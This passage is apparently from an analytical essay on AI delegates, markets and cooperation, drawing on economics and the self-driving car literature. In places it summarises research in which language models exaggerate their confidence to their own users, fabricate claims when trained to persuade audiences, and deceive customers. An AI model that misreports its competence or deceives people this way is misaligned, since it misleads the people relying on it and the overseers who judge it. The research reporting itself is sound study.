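| Maximise own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents chose the cooperative action 82 percent of the time, but they often made little effort. When there was no hidden effort, enforced contracts brought selfish agents to within 16 points of prosocial ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

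The near-perfect scores in the bottom row mainly show that models follow an instruction to help the group. The middle row is more informative about delegates that principals might use without changing their settings. Those models did badly without a contract but well with one, even when nobody enforced it. Telling them to maximise their own payoff removed most of that benefit, and any principal could add that instruction.

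Contracts can also fail because the agents write them badly. In a fishing simulation by Huang and colleagues, agents shared a pond whose stock regrew each month. They often set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain. When an enforced contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12 percent of rounds. When the stock regrew at a steady rate, groups with enforced contracts caught less in total than groups with no contract. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28 percent of rounds, but the software stopped them. Prosocial agents caught more and kept the pond stocked for longer.

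Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make such a group collapse and gain more than the others in the process. Each principal would therefore want to know that the other agents were prosocial before relying on them. The researchers suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code, as in Tennenholtz's games. In their own experiments, however, prosocial and selfish agents differed only in a passage of their instructions, which a principal could rewrite in seconds.

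## Markets where a delegate's disposition cannot be checked

A counterpart who cannot see a delegate's instructions has to judge it by the average delegate. This can drive trustworthy delegates out of a market even if no principal switches to a self-serving one. This is the lemons problem, also called adverse selection. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) described it using the market for used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

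### Total and partial collapse

Suppose firms use delegates to sell repair work, and the delegates differ in how conscientiously they get the work done. A job by a delegate of quality *q* costs its firm *q* and is worth 1.5*q* to the customer, so every job would create a gain. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Customers cannot tell the delegates apart, so they pay the same price, *p*, for every job.

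A firm sells only if the price covers its cost, so the delegates on offer range in quality from 0 to *p*, averaging *p*/2. The average job is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a customer who pays *p*. Customers would lose a quarter of their money on average at any price, so trade vanishes.

The market could unravel step by step. If every firm took part, the average job would be worth 0.75, so customers might start by offering that. Firms with quality above 0.75 would then leave, which would lower the average job's worth to 0.56, and customers would cut their offer to match. The offer would fall by a quarter each time and be below 0.06 by the tenth. Akerlof's example, with qualities from 0 to 2, ends the same way. He argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money customers lose to cheats.

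The collapse can also stop partway. Suppose quality ranges from 1 to 2 and a job is worth 1.2*q* to the customer. At a price *p* between 1 and 2, the average quality on offer is (1 + *p*)/2, so the average job is worth 0.6(1 + *p*). This equals the price when *p* is 1.5. The better half of the delegates then stay out of the market, and 58 percent of the possible gains from trade are lost.

Removing the worst delegates can bring the best ones back into the market. If a legal minimum or a provider's fixed limits raised the lowest quality from 1 to 1.4, the average job would be worth 2.04 with everyone taking part. Customers could then pay 2, which is enough to keep even the best delegate.

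In these examples, good delegates leave the market, but no delegate's quality changes. A firm that can change its delegate's quality also has a reason to lower it. With 100 firms selling at one price, a firm that raises its quality by 0.1 spends 0.1 more on each job but raises the average value of a job, and so the price, by only 0.0015. Akerlof made the same point about sellers in general, who share the reward for good quality with everyone else in the market. Hidden quality can therefore create the low private return that the dominance argument relies on.

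### Would full information solve the problem?

If customers could see the quality of each delegate, every firm would sell at a price between *q* and 1.5*q*. Full information therefore solves the problem in a lemons market, but it does not by itself solve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a player who knows what the other will do still gets more by defecting.

Hidden information is the problem if making every delegate's disposition visible, and changing nothing else, would let cooperative delegates earn as much as self-serving ones. If self-serving delegates would still earn more, the dominance argument applies, and a rule requiring disclosure would not be enough.

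Information helps in a lemons market because customers can act on it by paying more for a better delegate or refusing a worse one. Users of a rate-limited service can't do either, so they would wait just as long even if they knew exactly which assistants were taking extra capacity. They would need a way to act on the information, such as a delegate that cooperates only with delegates of the same kind.

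*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an experiment close to this test. Four experts competed for four customers, each with a big or a small problem. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. A solution was worth 10 to the customer. Only the expert knew which treatment a customer needed, and in the basic version an expert could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Doing this to a customer with a big problem saved the expert 4 and cost the customer 10, so a delegate that declined to do it was cooperative.

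When a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played both experts and customers in the basic version, no customer approached any expert, even when the experts were instructed to maximise the joint payoff. Customers could not see those instructions, and the prices were too high for anyone who expected a selfish expert. Standard theory had predicted some trade, at a price of 3.

In another version, human experts could let the model set prices and choose treatments on their behalf, and could choose its objective. Most did so, and a large share told it to maximise the joint payoff and not just their own. When customers could see the objective, these experts won most of the business from self-interested models and from experts who made their own decisions, and the market did better than one with only humans. The gain disappeared when the objective was hidden.

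This is the best evidence so far that cooperative delegates can win customers from self-serving ones when customers can see their objectives, but the experimenters guaranteed that each model had the objective shown. A real firm could advertise one objective and install another. Competition also favours the delegate that offers customers the most, which may not be the fairest. Erlei calculates that a delegate that aims for equal payoffs would give each side 3. It would lose its customers to one that maximises the total payoff, under which competition would leave customers with 5.

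### Principals who cannot judge their own delegates

Principals may also know too little about the delegates they have bought. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the economic term "agency loss" for the gap between what a principal intends and what the system does. It argues that hidden information is harmless if the agent's goals match the principal's, but language models may pursue goals of their own.

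Cooperative delegates go unrewarded when counterparts cannot see their disposition, but unraveling may slow down when principals cannot judge their own delegates. Suppose a provider charges an extra 0.6 a month for a self-serving delegate that it claims will earn the principal 1 more. A principal who thinks the claim is as likely to be false as true expects to gain 0.5, which is less than the extra charge, so switching isn't worthwhile. The market for self-serving delegates then has a lemons problem, because providers whose delegates really do earn more cannot prove it. Principals may not notice a difference even afterwards. In Project Deal, a trading experiment, users did not realise that they had a weaker agent.

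A lemons market can stay open if principals don't know how good their own delegates are. Akerlof noted that trade can continue if buyers and sellers have the same estimate of quality. If the repair firms knew only that their delegates' average quality was 0.5, they would expect a job to cost them 0.5, and customers would expect it to be worth 0.75. All the firms could trade until they learned the quality of their own delegates.

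But this protection is unreliable. A principal who wants a considerate delegate cannot check for that either, so a provider could sell a pushy delegate as a considerate one. The protection also wears off for firms that make enough deals to compare results.

Asking the delegate may not help. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who either does a task herself or pays an agent to try it. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. It earns a fee whenever she hires it, and she sees how well it does only if she hires it. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version, because a user who believed every report would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

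Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. The researchers also gave it real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. When they asked for its confidence outside the game, the average was 10 percentage points above its accuracy. In the game, the gap grew to 19 points.

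They calculated that with reports like those in the first test, a trusting user would lose 68 percent of what she would gain from an honest agent. Even if she knew how often the agent exaggerated, 71 percent of that loss would remain, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed. The user in these tests was a mathematical rule, and real people may be more or less trusting. The experiment tested whether an agent is honest with its principal about its own competence, so it doesn't show how the agent would treat anyone else.

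People also struggle to judge hidden competence from experience. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, either by themselves or with one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones, the lemons, 15 percent. Participants with no information about the systems used them too little when three of the ten were lemons and too much when nine were, and they learned little over time.

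A label showing each system's test accuracy helped, although a third of the lemons also scored high. When three of the ten systems were lemons, seven of the eight high scorers were good. When nine were lemons, only one of the four high scorers was good, and the label helped much less. Participants who faced nine lemons and could see everything relevant avoided the lemons, but they still delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions and earned about 20 percent less than if they had always used the good system.

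Erlei and colleagues studied only competence and explicitly left out alignment with human values. They also held the price and the share of lemons fixed, so the experiment could not show whether good systems would leave the market.

### When silence is a bad sign

Sellers of good products have a reason to prove their quality, which could rescue a lemons market without regulation. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows the number inside and may keep quiet but cannot lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty.

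In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but not misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever he withholds is bad, so he does best to reveal everything.

Suppose delegates come in five equally common grades of trustworthiness, which counterparts value at 1 to 5. If a delegate doesn't disclose its grade, counterparts pay it the average value of all delegates that don't disclose theirs.

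| Grades still silent | Payment to a silent delegate | Best silent grade's payoff from free disclosure | The same if disclosure costs 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.8 |

If disclosure is free, those with grade 5 disclose first, then those with grade 4, and so on until only those with grade 1 are left, who have nothing to gain by disclosing. This kind of unraveling ends secrecy rather than cooperation. If disclosure costs 1.2, the unraveling stops after grade 4, because those with grade 3 get 2 by staying silent and only 1.8 by disclosing. If disclosure costs more than 2, nobody discloses.

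Counterparts also have to know that a silent seller has something to hide. Otherwise, according to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, sellers with bad results can pass for sellers with no results. Suppose half of all delegates are trustworthy and worth 10 to a counterpart, and the rest are worth nothing. If audits give a clear result only 60 percent of the time, 29 percent of the silent delegates are trustworthy. Counterparts would pay about 2.9 for a silent delegate, even if its owner knew it was worth nothing. As long as many honest providers have no convincing evidence of their delegates' dispositions, silence will not count heavily against providers of untrustworthy delegates.

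Too much evidence can also be a problem, because if buyers can take in only a few pieces of data, Milgrom's salesman reports the most favourable ones. Erlei and colleagues note that real sellers often bury bad news or make their products hard to compare. They also cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved practices at restaurants and drew customers to the cleaner ones.

A disposition is harder to verify than the number of apples in a box. Where quality is too costly to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. A provider could similarly promise compensation whenever its delegate cancelled a confirmed booking. But a warranty covers only harms people can notice and prove. Someone who accepted a poor price because a delegate lied about a rival offer might never discover the lie.

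### Checking which model is running

A counterpart who wanted to verify a delegate's disposition might start by confirming which model it runs on, but even paying customers can find this difficult. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could save money by secretly replacing a large model with a smaller or compressed one. The provider could avoid detection by recognising test questions or mixing answers from both models.

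In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such substitutions among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 models from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers, and another three differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent on a set of medical questions through Google's service, but about 37 percent through the resellers.

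These findings mostly concern competence, but the substitutes also behaved differently in safety tests. Some gave less harmful answers than the official model, while others had harmfulness scores nearly twice as high. Someone who knew how the advertised model usually behaves could be wrong about the one they were dealing with. Zhang and colleagues caution that such tests can support a suspicion of substitution but can't prove it, and that a service that passes may later switch models. Their results for three unofficial resellers are weak evidence about the large providers.

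Detection methods are improving. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that uses a service's answers to estimate how much of its traffic goes to a model other than the one it claims to use. The estimate averaged 53 percent when a different model answered every request, but only 4 percent when the claimed model ran with a slightly different setting for randomness. The audit is designed to ignore such adjustments, because an honest provider may make them. Even a perfect check of the model would not verify the delegate's disposition, because the principal can still rewrite the delegate's instructions.

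## Comparison with races to the bottom

Providers also influence how considerate delegates are, because they set the defaults and the fixed limits. A provider may loosen those limits for fear of losing users to a less scrupulous rival. Economists have studied similar behavior among governments, which may cut taxes or relax standards for fear of losing business to one another. If they all do so, none gains business from the others and all may end up worse off. Economists call this a race to the bottom.

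### Towns that compete for investment

Zodrow and Mieszkowski gave one of the first formal models of a race to the bottom in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (1986), and John Wilson published a similar one the same year. In the model, many identical towns pay for local services by taxing capital, such as factories and equipment. The total amount of capital is fixed, but it moves to wherever it earns the most after tax, while residents stay where they are. Each town sets the tax that is best for its own residents, taking the other towns' taxes as given.

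Let *T* be the tax on each unit of capital, *K* the capital in a town, and *φ* the amount that leaves if the town raises its tax by 1. The increase costs residents *K* in private spending but raises only *K* − *Tφ* for services, because the departing capital no longer pays tax. The town therefore stops raising its tax when residents value one more unit of services at

1/(1 − *Tφ*/*K*)

units of private spending. This is more than 1, although a unit of services costs only 1 to provide, so residents would benefit from more services. Each town treats departing capital as a loss and ignores the other towns' gain. If all towns raised the tax together, no capital would move.

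Suppose two towns have 100 units of capital each, and 10 units leave a town if its tax is 1 higher than the other's. When both charge *T*, residents value another unit of services at 1.75 − 0.25*T*. The best common tax is 3, where that value is 1. But the towns settle at 2, where the value is 1.25, which matches the formula's result of 1/(1 − 20/100). The table is based on the assumption that the return on capital falls steadily as a town gets more of it.

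| | Both charge 3 | First cuts to 2 | Both charge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital in each town | 100 and 100 | 110 and 90 | 100 and 100 |
| Spending on services | 300 and 300 | 220 and 270 | 200 and 200 |
| Residents' gain or loss | 0 and 0 | +14.5 and −28.6 | −12.5 and −12.5 |

If the towns can only choose a tax of 3 or 2, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If they can also choose lower taxes, the race still stops at 2, because residents would lose more in services from a further cut than they would gain from investment. With many small towns instead of two, capital would leave more readily and the tax would settle at about 1.4. The "bottom" in this model is therefore a level of services that is too low, but not zero.

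Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that the problem disappears if towns can charge each resident a fixed sum instead, because such a charge doesn't drive capital away. The same reasoning applies to standards. A strict pollution limit, for example, costs businesses money and may lead them to move.

### From towns to providers

The model can apply to AI delegates in two ways. Providers may compete for users by loosening limits, or principals may compete for customers through their delegates.

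| Competing towns | Competing providers | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that can move | Users who can switch | Customers who can buy elsewhere |
| Tax or standard | Limits on how a delegate may treat others | Honesty of a delegate's claims |
| Too few services for residents | More harm to users from each other's delegates | Worse treatment of customers |

The third entry in the middle column needs more explanation, because a provider's users can harm each other. Suppose two providers each serve five of the ten principals in the earlier example, where a self-serving delegate raises its own principal's payoff by 2 and lowers every principal's payoff by 1. If the first provider makes all its delegates self-serving, each of its users gets 2 − 5 = −3, while the second provider's users each get −5. If one of them moved to the first provider, that user would get 2 − 6 = −4. So the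 first provider attracts users even though it has made its existing users worse off. If the second provider does the same, everyone gets 2 − 10 = −8.

A town also has a better reason for restraint than a provider does. Zodrow and Mieszkowski assume that a town's services benefit only its own residents, but much of the benefit of a considerate delegate goes to people who use another provider or none. So the race to the bottom could go further among providers.

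A provider sets defaults for millions of users at once, so its decision can change the market overnight, without the gradual imitation among users described earlier. But a few large providers can watch each other, and one that expects its rivals to match any loosening of defaults immediately has little hope of gaining users that way. Regulators also have far fewer decisions to monitor than if every user chose separately.

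Providers differ in price and capability too. If a self-serving delegate is worth 1 more to a user, a provider whose delegate is worth 3 more for other reasons can keep its limits without losing that user. But if loosening the limits would let it charge 1 more, it still has a financial incentive to loosen them.

Users may also want different things. In the standard tax model, as Brueckner describes it, residents cannot move and all want the same services. The economist Charles Tiebout earlier described people moving to towns that offered their preferred mix of taxes and services. If some users value considerate delegates for their own sake, providers could specialise as Tiebout's towns do, and unraveling would be partial.

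Competition can also harm a provider's own users. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that this happens when firms earn money by profiling people for advertisers. It cites the UK competition authority's finding that firms earn about 70 percent less if they forgo targeted advertising while their rivals use it. It proposes aligning firms' interests with those of their users. This would not stop a race between providers of delegates, since a provider funded by subscriptions may already share its users' interests and serve them at other people's expense.

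### The dispute over company charters

A US company can register in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs the relationship between the company's managers and shareholders. Most of the largest companies register in Delaware. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reports that registration fees provided an average of 17 percent of Delaware's tax revenue from 1966 to 2000.

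William Cary argued in 1974 that competition between US states to register companies was a race to the bottom, because managers choose where to register and states therefore attract companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies registered under bad law. Suppose a state's law lets managers divert 5 of every 100 dollars of a company's value. Investors who expect this will pay only 95 dollars for shares that would otherwise be worth 100. The company then finds it harder to raise money, and someone could buy it cheaply, replace the managers and register it elsewhere. In Winter's view, managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore choose law that is good for shareholders.

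The two agreed that states compete and that companies can move easily, but disagreed about whether the people harmed by a decision can make the decision-makers bear the consequences. Romano, a long-standing participant in the debate, concludes that the data mostly support Winter and that competition has tended to produce the laws investors want, though not perfectly.

Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned in 2002 whether most states compete at all. Other states had not copied Delaware's combination of high fees and a specialised court, and their officials showed little interest in attracting companies. Romano answers that states compete defensively, revising their laws to keep local companies from leaving for Delaware. *The Race to the Middle* describes how states might instead adopt similar, mainstream rules because businesses prefer familiar ones and unusual rules might provoke federal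 intervention.

Winter's reply applies to delegates only when the people they harm can respond. Customers, for example, often can, whereas users of an overloaded online service can't. Romano herself considers corporate law a favourable case for competition because almost all its costs and benefits fall on managers and shareholders.

### Environmental and labour standards

Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. A race requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set rules in order to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that both conditions rarely hold. More often, local politics produced different rules in different places, much as in Tiebout's model. Where rules did become more alike, the usual reason was deliberate coordination or imitation.

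There may be no race partly because limits are already in place. The legal scholar Peter Swire accepts that critics of the race-to-the-bottom claim in environmental law made cogent points. But he argues that competition between US states would probably cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum standards.

Standards can also rise. In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" after the state's strict rules on car emissions. Carmakers had to meet those rules to sell in a very large market, and other states later adopted them. A large marketplace could influence delegates in a similar way if it could check whether they met its standard and admitted only those that did.

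Given this history, the incentive alone is not enough to infer a race. For AI delegates, the case would also need evidence that users leave providers because their delegates are restrained, and that providers loosen their limits to keep those users.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over customers, voters or social media users makes them less honest. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

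For each training item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each explained their thoughts and chose a message. One method trained the first model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked the test messages for several kinds of harmful content.

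The table gives results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the audience liked the trained model's messages no more than the original model's.

| Task and model | Win rate against original model | Type of content checked | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
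| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts also increased. Across both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the two exceptions, Llama's social media posts won more often but contained fewer unsupported figures.

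The increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute ones. Llama's 14 percent rise in misrepresentation was from about 23 to 27 of the 1,024 pitches. El and Zou's abstract pairs that 14 percent with a "6.3% increase in sales", but the sales figure comes from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. That figure also measures how often the audience chose the pitch, not how much anyone sold. The abstract's election figures also combine results from different models.

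The checks were fairly crude. El and Zou counted any figure missing from the source as "disinformation", whether or not it was true. For example, one post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. They compared the checks with human judgments of 20 messages for each type of harm, and the two mostly agreed, though the check for unsafe encouragement missed more cases.

The simulated audiences are a further limitation. Their profiles included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou used demographic profiles instead, training still improved win rates, and misrepresentation and populism still increased. But the frequency of unsupported figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

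El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. Their statistical test treated the choices as independent, but only 38 people made them, judging 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than the test indicates. The participants had no reason to check the claims and did not buy anything. Real customers can return a product or leave a bad review, which El and Zou acknowledge might discourage fabrication.

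The experiment shows how a seller could end up with a less honest delegate without asking for one, by training it to succeed with customers. It does not fully simulate a race, because each model trained on its own competing messages and no rival changed its behaviour in response.

El and Zou's paper also gives a small example of a provider's restraint. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI rejected the job, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. But El and Zou could train Qwen and Llama for elections on their own computers, in one or two hours per run.

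### Later experiments

No one appears to have repeated El and Zou's experiment exactly, but related tests have found similar effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Some were apparently mistakes, since the models often failed to identify them as false.

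*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that when AI buyers and sellers negotiated directly, training either one for its own gain made it a stronger and less honest bargainer. Training both together reduced their joint gains, as one would expect from the unraveling argument.

More deception does not always bring more success. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents that were explicitly allowed to deceive did so more but did not win more often. One group won 80 percent of the time when its instructions did not mention deception and 66 percent when they allowed it. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, both logical arguments and several dishonest tactics were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so a delegate can be persuasive without being dishonest.

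The direction of training matters as well. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model deceived customers 21 percent of the time before further training, 23 to 25 percent after training that favoured the business, and 17 to 18 percent after training that favoured honesty. The paper treats these small differences as suggestive only. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for dishonest ones. Sellers would still need a reason to use such training if a dishonest delegate sold more. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) considers whether penalties to an agent's reputation, which a marketplace operator could impose on every seller, might provide that reason.

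## What people want from self-driving cars

A race between providers can start only if enough buyers prefer the less considerate product. Researchers have asked people directly about this preference in the case of self-driving cars. Such a car might have to choose between hitting several pedestrians and swerving into a barrier, killing its passenger. A "utilitarian" car does whatever kills the fewest people, even if its own passenger dies. A self-protective car gives priority to protecting its passenger. In the unraveling argument's terms, the utilitarian car is a cooperative delegate and the self-protective car is a self-serving one.

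### Six surveys from 2015

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys with 1,928 participants, all US residents who earned 25 cents each. Numbers in the table without a percent sign are medians on a scale that ran up to 100, unless marked otherwise.

| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
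| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved for one pedestrian, more as the number rose |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car? | Utilitarian, with a family member aboard: 19; self-protective: 50 |
| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among different programs? | Utilitarian: 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own |
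| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car? | If the law requires the sacrifice: 21; if not: 59 |

Imagining a family member in the car lowered people's moral approval of the sacrifice, but average approval stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Imagining this also made people more inclined to buy the self-protective car, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated reprint of the paper.

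The fourth survey separates what people want for others from what they want for themselves. A program that killed one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three questions. A program that killed its own passenger to save ten did well on morality and as a program for other people's cars, but lost points when participants thought about buying it. They therefore seem to have objected to the passenger's death rather than to swerving. A later commentary, also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes three options in these surveys: a utilitarian car, a self-protective car and one that picks at random. An even split would have given each about 33 points, so the 33 points are not a flat rejection.

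### Which step the surveys support

These results support the first step of the unraveling argument, that a self-serving delegate is better for its principal. People approve of cooperative cars for others but prefer self-protective ones for themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that few people would be willing to ride in a utilitarian car if both kinds were on sale. The researchers did not ask whether people's answers would depend on which cars others bought. That probably matters little here, because a car can protect its own passenger in the same way whatever programs other cars run.

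The surveys do much less to support the claim that everyone ends up worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, people should welcome a rule that binds everybody, much as Schelling's hockey player expected no objection to compulsory helmets. But the survey participants did object, and even when they imagined riding alone, their average support for regulation was only between 36 and 48 out of 100.

They may have distrusted the government, or thought of themselves only as passengers and not as pedestrians. But some may prefer a world of self-protective cars, and they face no dilemma. People can call a car moral without expecting to benefit when everybody owns one. Participants in the sixth survey could also refuse to buy any self-driving car, so the drop from 59 to 21 does not show which kind they would rather have on every road.

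### When owners would lose

Suppose, with invented figures, that each car has a one-in-a-million chance per year of having to choose between its only passenger and ten pedestrians. If a million owners all have utilitarian cars, one passenger a year dies this way, compared with ten pedestrians if the cars are all self-protective. If those pedestrians are also car owners, and all owners are equally exposed to traffic, a switch by everyone to self-protective cars raises each owner's annual risk from 1 to 10 in a million. Yet the owners face a prisoner's dilemma, because one who switches alone escapes the passenger's risk and adds almost nothing to their own risk on foot.

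An owner who rarely walks near traffic might bear only a twentieth of an equal share of the pedestrians' risk, or 0.5 in a million, and would be better off if all cars were self-protective. The break-even point is a tenth of an equal share when ten pedestrians are in danger, and half an equal share when two are. People who walk but own no car are worse off when all cars are self-protective. Whether most buyers face a dilemma depends on how much time they spend on foot, which the surveys did not measure.

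### Rare dilemmas and imaginary purchases

No one in the surveys bought a car, and respondents' choices did not affect their pay, unlike in some experiments where people program vehicles. The surveys also described higher stakes than most dealings between delegates involve. A passenger who might die has a far stronger reason to be selfish than a user who might wait a few seconds longer for an online service.

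The risk is tiny. At one in a million a year, someone who would pay $10 to avoid it should accept a utilitarian car that costs $11 a year less to run. By comparison, the 36,560 road deaths in the United States in 2018 amount to about 110 per million residents. A buyer who thought in probabilities would care much more about how well the car avoids accidents than about whom it is programmed to save. Participants had to picture the crash itself, in some cases with their own child aboard, which probably exaggerates how much the program would matter to someone buying a car. However, Bonnefon and colleagues expect such cases to influence real decisions disproportionately too, because they are so emotional.

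Real cars also have to act without knowing the outcome. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (Kahl, 2021) describes experiments by Meder and colleagues in which a car could stay in its lane and perhaps hit a pedestrian, or swerve and perhaps hit a bystander. When the chance of hitting the bystander was unknown, people preferred the car to stay in its lane, even with an 80 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian. An engineer quoted in that work said the answer is almost always to "slam on the brakes". If so, passengers and pedestrians usually want the same thing from the car.

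Some people may want the utilitarian car for themselves. Kahl reads the charts for the third survey as showing that participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred it, and he points out that most cars carry only one person. He also cites a suggestion by Shariff and colleagues that a utilitarian car could have a recognisable design, like the Toyota Prius, so that its owner gets credit for the choice. If enough buyers valued that credit more than the small extra risk, unraveling would be partial.

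The preferences in these surveys may not carry over to everyday driving. A car that forces its way into a queue saves its owner a few seconds and delays everyone behind it. Someone who is unwilling to die to save ten strangers might still be happy to let them merge. But people may also feel much less guilty about delaying strangers than about killing them, and so readily choose a car that cuts in.

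### Surveys in other countries

Later studies agree that people favour whoever's place they imagine themselves in, but differ on how strongly. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, cite a study by Liu and Liu that found the same gap as Bonnefon and colleagues. Liu and Liu's participants were more willing to use, and to pay extra for, a self-protective car than a utilitarian one.

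In their own experiments in Germany, Mayer and colleagues randomly assigned 1,390 people to the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer and asked how the car should act. Those in the passenger's role were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, but most of them still wanted the car to do so if it would save two or more pedestrians. In a further experiment, the researchers used a questioning technique that conceals each person's answer and found no sign that people had claimed to be more self-sacrificing than they were.

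This is consistent with the American results, because Mayer and colleagues asked what the car should do, and most Americans also approved of the sacrifice until they thought about buying the car. But only 23 percent of the Americans approved of sacrificing a passenger for a single pedestrian, whereas most of the German participants preferred it.

The Czech survey in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (Zackova and Romportl, 2018) looks more like the American one on this point. Of the respondents who imagined sitting in the car, 73.3 percent let a pedestrian die instead of themselves. Others imagined voting on a rule for all cars, and 79.7 percent chose to let the pedestrian die. If people were more generous as citizens than as passengers, the second figure should be lower, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Zackova and Romportl did not ask about buying, and their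 respondents were younger and better educated than the average Czech.

Answers also depend on how long people have to think. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies covering more than ten thousand decisions. People who decided quickly were more likely to sacrifice the passenger, while those with more time were more likely to save the larger number. Because answers vary so much between countries and methods, it is hard to predict what share of buyers would choose either car.

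### Choosing without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the rules of society as if behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied this idea in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. For self-driving cars, participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the ten people involved, so they would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law made the car swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if it made the car stay on course. People who first reasoned this way then made more utilitarian choices about policy for such cars.

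Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that Bonnefon and colleagues had shown participants the crash only from inside the car, although every buyer is also a pedestrian. When participants were shown both perspectives, with an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, they became more willing to buy and ride in the utilitarian car and to spend more on it, and the gap between their moral approval of the car and their willingness to buy it disappeared.

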